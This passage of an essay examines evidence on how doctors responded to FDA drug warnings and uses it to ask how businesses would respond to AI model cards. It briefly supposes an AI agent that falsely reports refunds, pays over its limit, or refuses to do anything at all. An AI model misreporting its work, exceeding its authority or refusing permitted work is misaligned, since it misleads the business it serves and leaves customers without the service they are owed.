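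Between the 2013 and 2016 warnings, patients filled a prescription for one of the drugs after 7.4% of visits. After the 2016 warning, the rate was 5.4%. Only part of this drop of two percentage points can be credited to the 2016 warning, because prescribing had been falling by 0.18 points a month even before the 2013 warning. Once the researchers allowed for that trend, the immediate drop in 2016 was 0.77 points. Primary care doctors cut back more sharply than other doctors.

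The same analysis found that prescribing jumped by 3.42 points after the 2013 warning. A warning about nerve damage is unlikely to have made doctors keener on the drugs. More likely, the earlier decline was levelling off, which a straight line can't capture. The method is better than comparing averages, but it still depends on a guess about what would have happened without the warning.

The older evidence is also mixed. *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey, 2012) reviewed 49 studies covering 16 drugs or drug groups. Some warnings had strong and immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none. Repeated warnings reduced new use more than existing use, as with montelukast. Warnings meant for one group of patients often affected others too.

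Use fell especially sharply after warnings about a single drug, though the number of patients who switched to a similar drug varied. When the FDA advised doctors to monitor patients more closely, they generally prescribed the drug less and increased monitoring only modestly and briefly. If deployers react the same way, a vendor that advises them to check an agent's work more often may lose some customers without getting the rest to check much more.

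Readers seem more likely to act on warnings that give clear instructions. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compared two warnings, from 2004 and 2009, about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia in Scotland. The evidence that the warning reduced prescribing was much stronger for the first than for the second. The two differed in design and distribution, so the study can't isolate the effect of the wording, but the result fits earlier findings that warnings work better when they state clearly what the prescriber should do.

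### When ignoring the warning pays

A reader may understand a warning and still have a financial reason to ignore it. One example involves drugs that treat anaemia by making the body produce more red blood cells. In March 2007, after trials had linked aggressive treatment to deaths and heart attacks, the FDA added a boxed warning telling doctors to use the lowest dose that would let patients with kidney disease avoid a blood transfusion.

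Thamer, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients*, compared prescribing in the 30 months before a safety warning with the 30 months after it. The average weekly dose was 7% lower after the warning, but they found no significant change at the time of the warning in their time-series analysis.

Non-profit clinics, which had been giving an average of about 13,500 units a week, responded by cutting this by about 2,500. For-profit clinics had been giving about 21,000 and made no significant cut. Insurers paid for these drugs by the amount used, and the drugs provided around 22% of dialysis clinics' income.

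Profit can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two largest for-profit chains cut its doses, while the largest non-profit chain raised them from a low level. Doctors also made large dose cuts for patients whose red blood cell levels were already above the recommended range, the group to which the warning most clearly applied. Even so, about 41% of monthly readings after the warning were still above that range.

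Doctors treating cancer patients cut back much more. *Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents in the Management of Anemia* reports that claims for the drugs among chemotherapy patients in South Carolina's Medicaid program, which insures people on low incomes, fell from 2,243 in 2006 to 714 in 2008.

The FDA later added a stricter requirement for cancer care. Doctors had to obtain a certificate before prescribing the drugs and complete a form with each patient confirming that they had discussed the risks. This form came too late to explain the difference between cancer care and dialysis. The FDA approved the program in 2010, and it was fully in place only in 2011, after most of the fall.

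Medicare also restricted payment for erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in cancer care in 2007, the year of the boxed warning. According to the FDA's *Information on Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents (ESA)*, the agency's program for the drugs had "minimal impact" on use beyond the changes that followed the payment limit and the FDA's earlier actions. The FDA ended the program in 2017.

Doctors in the US veterans' health system earn a fixed salary, so they had no profit to lose by prescribing less. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, found that these doctors were already using the two main drugs of this type less for cancer patients before 2007. Around the time of the boxed warning, a patient's chance of receiving one drug fell by a further 4.3 percentage points, and the chance of receiving the other fell by 3.1. By 2012,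 only about 1% of chemotherapy patients with anaemia received either drug.

After the FDA introduced the form, these doctors also started treatment at lower red blood cell levels. Hoque and colleagues think the discussion may have made patients and doctors more reluctant to use the drugs. Another possible explanation is that so few veterans received the drugs by then that those who still did were unusually ill. The researchers found no fall in blood clots or deaths after either the warning or the form.

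A comparison of salaried doctors with for-profit clinics suggests that payment matters, but they treated different diseases under different payment rules. The evidence on signed forms and similar requirements is generally weak. By January 2021, the FDA required extra safety steps for 51 drugs or groups of drugs, but *Patient and Caregiver Experiences* notes that little is known about how much these steps make drug use safer.

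Deployers have similar incentives. If the furniture shop saves $30,000 a year by not paying staff to approve refunds, it has a reason to downplay a warning. A vendor could require the shop to confirm that it has read the system card, but experience with cancer drugs suggests this might change little. The shop might respond much faster if its insurer refused to cover losses from an agent without a refund cap.

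### A warning that may have cost lives

In November 2007, about 18 months after approving the stop-smoking drug varenicline, the FDA warned of reports of suicidal thoughts and erratic behavior in people taking it. The agency issued a stronger advisory in February 2008 and required a boxed warning in July 2009. A large trial published in 2016 found no significant increase in psychiatric problems compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo, and the FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

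Many doctors and patients had acted on the warnings. Desai, Good and colleagues found in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* (2019) that the number of veterans taking varenicline fell by 68.7% within a year of the 2008 advisory, from 32,581 a quarter to 10,182. Medicaid prescriptions fell by 38.0% over the same period. Most of the decline among veterans therefore came before the boxed warning, so a study that began with that warning would have missed it.

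The researchers estimated that another 411,712 veterans would have received the drug if use had stayed at its 2008 level until 2016. They assumed that about 5% of them, or 20,544 people, would have quit smoking, and projected that their not quitting would lead to 454 deaths.

That estimate is very uncertain because it relies on data about other groups of smokers and assumes that use would have stayed level. Many veterans may have switched to nicotine replacement, whose use rose by 32.1% in the year after the advisory. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that readers might find the estimate speculative, and they cite a British study that found no difference in deaths between users of the two treatments. But the British study followed patients for only two years, which is short for measuring the benefits of quitting smoking.

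It's also unclear how much of the decline the FDA's warnings caused. Congress held a hostile hearing about veterans and varenicline in 2008, and the veterans' health system added its own warnings and required doctors to assess patients for suicide risk before prescribing the drug. The smaller fall in Medicaid probably better reflects the effect of the FDA's warnings, though news coverage could have influenced those patients too.

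The FDA's early warnings about varenicline still seem defensible. It had received reports of serious harm, and most of the 4,690 people in the trials before approval had been in studies lasting only 12 weeks. The mistake was harmful partly because use was slow to recover. Two years after the FDA removed the boxed warning, 18,909 veterans a quarter were taking the drug, still far below the earlier peak.

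Researchers who only measure whether use fell would count these warnings as a success. To judge a warning properly, they also need to know whether the danger was real and what people used instead.

### Benefits and harms on one page

A drug facts box is a one-page table that shows how many people experienced each benefit or harm with a drug, and how many did without it or with an alternative. Readers can use it to weigh side effects against benefits, which they can't do with a list of warnings.

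Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, who developed the drug facts box, tested it in two randomised trials published in 2009. They gave people drug advertisements with either the box or the usual small print. In one trial, 68% of people with the box chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% with the small print. In the other, 72% correctly stated how much a cholesterol drug reduced the risk of heart trouble, compared with 9%. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* also concludes that the box improves understanding and leads to more informed choices, although Woloshin co-wrote it.

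These differences are large, but the comparison was with advertising small print, which is easy to improve on. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, tested the layout more strictly by comparing tables with text among 2,305 UK residents. People understood the tables slightly better. Most of the gain in the earlier trials may therefore have come from giving readers the right numbers, and only a little from putting them in a table.

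*Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* tested three replacements for a standard leaflet. Two used a drug facts box, and the third gave the numbers in ordinary prose. The survey asked how often side effects occur and how often the drug causes them. People can't work out how often the drug is the cause if the leaflet omits how often the same symptoms occur without it.

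The evidence is promising but limited. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that a guideline on health information could include only two small trials that compared fact boxes with other formats. Both were positive, but the guideline treated them as too little evidence for a clear recommendation. The 2009 trials also asked people what they would choose in an imagined situation, and patients with a doctor in front of them may choose differently.

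The shop could use a similar table for AI models, with one row for false reports of refunds and another for payments over the limit. Each row would give the rates for the new model and the old one. The table should also show how often each model resolves a customer's complaint, because the safest model might be one that refuses to do anything.

### What is known about AI deployers

Outsiders usually can't see which models a business considered, let alone whether it added a safeguard such as a refund cap after reading a system card. Claims about how deployers use these documents therefore often rest on experience or common sense. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that developers choosing between similar models wanted reliable information about performance and limitations, and passed over vendors who didn't provide it. This is plausible,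 and downloads rose in one part of the experiment that added cards to Hugging Face models. But a developer can prefer a model with a card without reading its list of limitations.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should decide what to publish by asking who will read it and what decision it could change. Test results may help customers, for example, but are unlikely to mean much to investors. They address what would be useful to readers, which is easier to judge than what readers actually do. Both also have a stake in the subject, since Wallace works for an organisation that publishes disclosure recommendations and that organisation is a client of Allison-Hope's.

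On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the clearest recent example of a model card that deployers could act on. It covers a much simpler product than a chatbot, a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. ROOST, which makes free safety tools for online platforms, calls it the first model card for a classifier of this kind in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

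Platforms already recognise known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints, but they need a classifier to find new ones. They also have to decide how suspicious an image must look before a person reviews it. A low threshold catches more abuse but also sends reviewers more harmless images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) say in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that information about how well a model works helps organisations set this threshold and decide when to involve human reviewers.

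According to the card, the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. A platform that read this could lower its threshold or rely more on other ways to find abuse.

The card also explains why the share of flags that are correct may be very different in real use than in testing. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. In a test set where half the images show abuse, more than 99% of its flags are correct. On a platform where only 100 of 10 million uploads show abuse, it catches 90 of those 100 but also flags about 10,000 harmless images, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. A platform that planned its staffing from the test result alone would have far too few reviewers.

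ROOST also praises the card for stating what OpenAI hasn't tested, such as video. But these specialists aren't entirely independent. ROOST was OpenAI's launch partner for the classifier, and Camille François of ROOST co-wrote the article with Rodriguez. Another co-author, Margaret Mitchell, led the original proposal for model cards. The article appeared eight days after the card, so the specialists were judging how deployers could use the figures, without evidence of how deployers had used them.

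A classifier is also easier to document than a chatbot, because a tester can compare its answer for each image with the correct one. The furniture shop's agent can go wrong in many more ways.

Even a good card doesn't show whether competing products are better. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better or worse for Black children, because their developers don't publish cards. A platform that rejected OpenAI's classifier because of the 61.3% figure might therefore replace it with a worse one. As in the varenicline case, the reader would have acted on the warning and still ended up worse off. Rejecting the classifier for that reason would also discourage other vendors from publishing such figures.

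Vendors could learn more about how deployers react to warnings, because they can see when customers change models. After Anthropic published its full sandbox results in November, for example, it could have checked whether customers moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 faster than before. The answer would be hard to interpret, since Mythos 5.2 had come out only two weeks before the results and customers had other reasons to upgrade. Anthropic also couldn't see most of the safeguards customers built into their own software.

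A randomised experiment would avoid much of this difficulty. Researchers could give some managers a card with measured rates of misbehaviour and others a card with only general cautions, then ask both groups to choose a model and set the agent's permissions. Managers might be more careful in an experiment than at work, but the results would at least show whether a precise warning changes the safeguards they choose.
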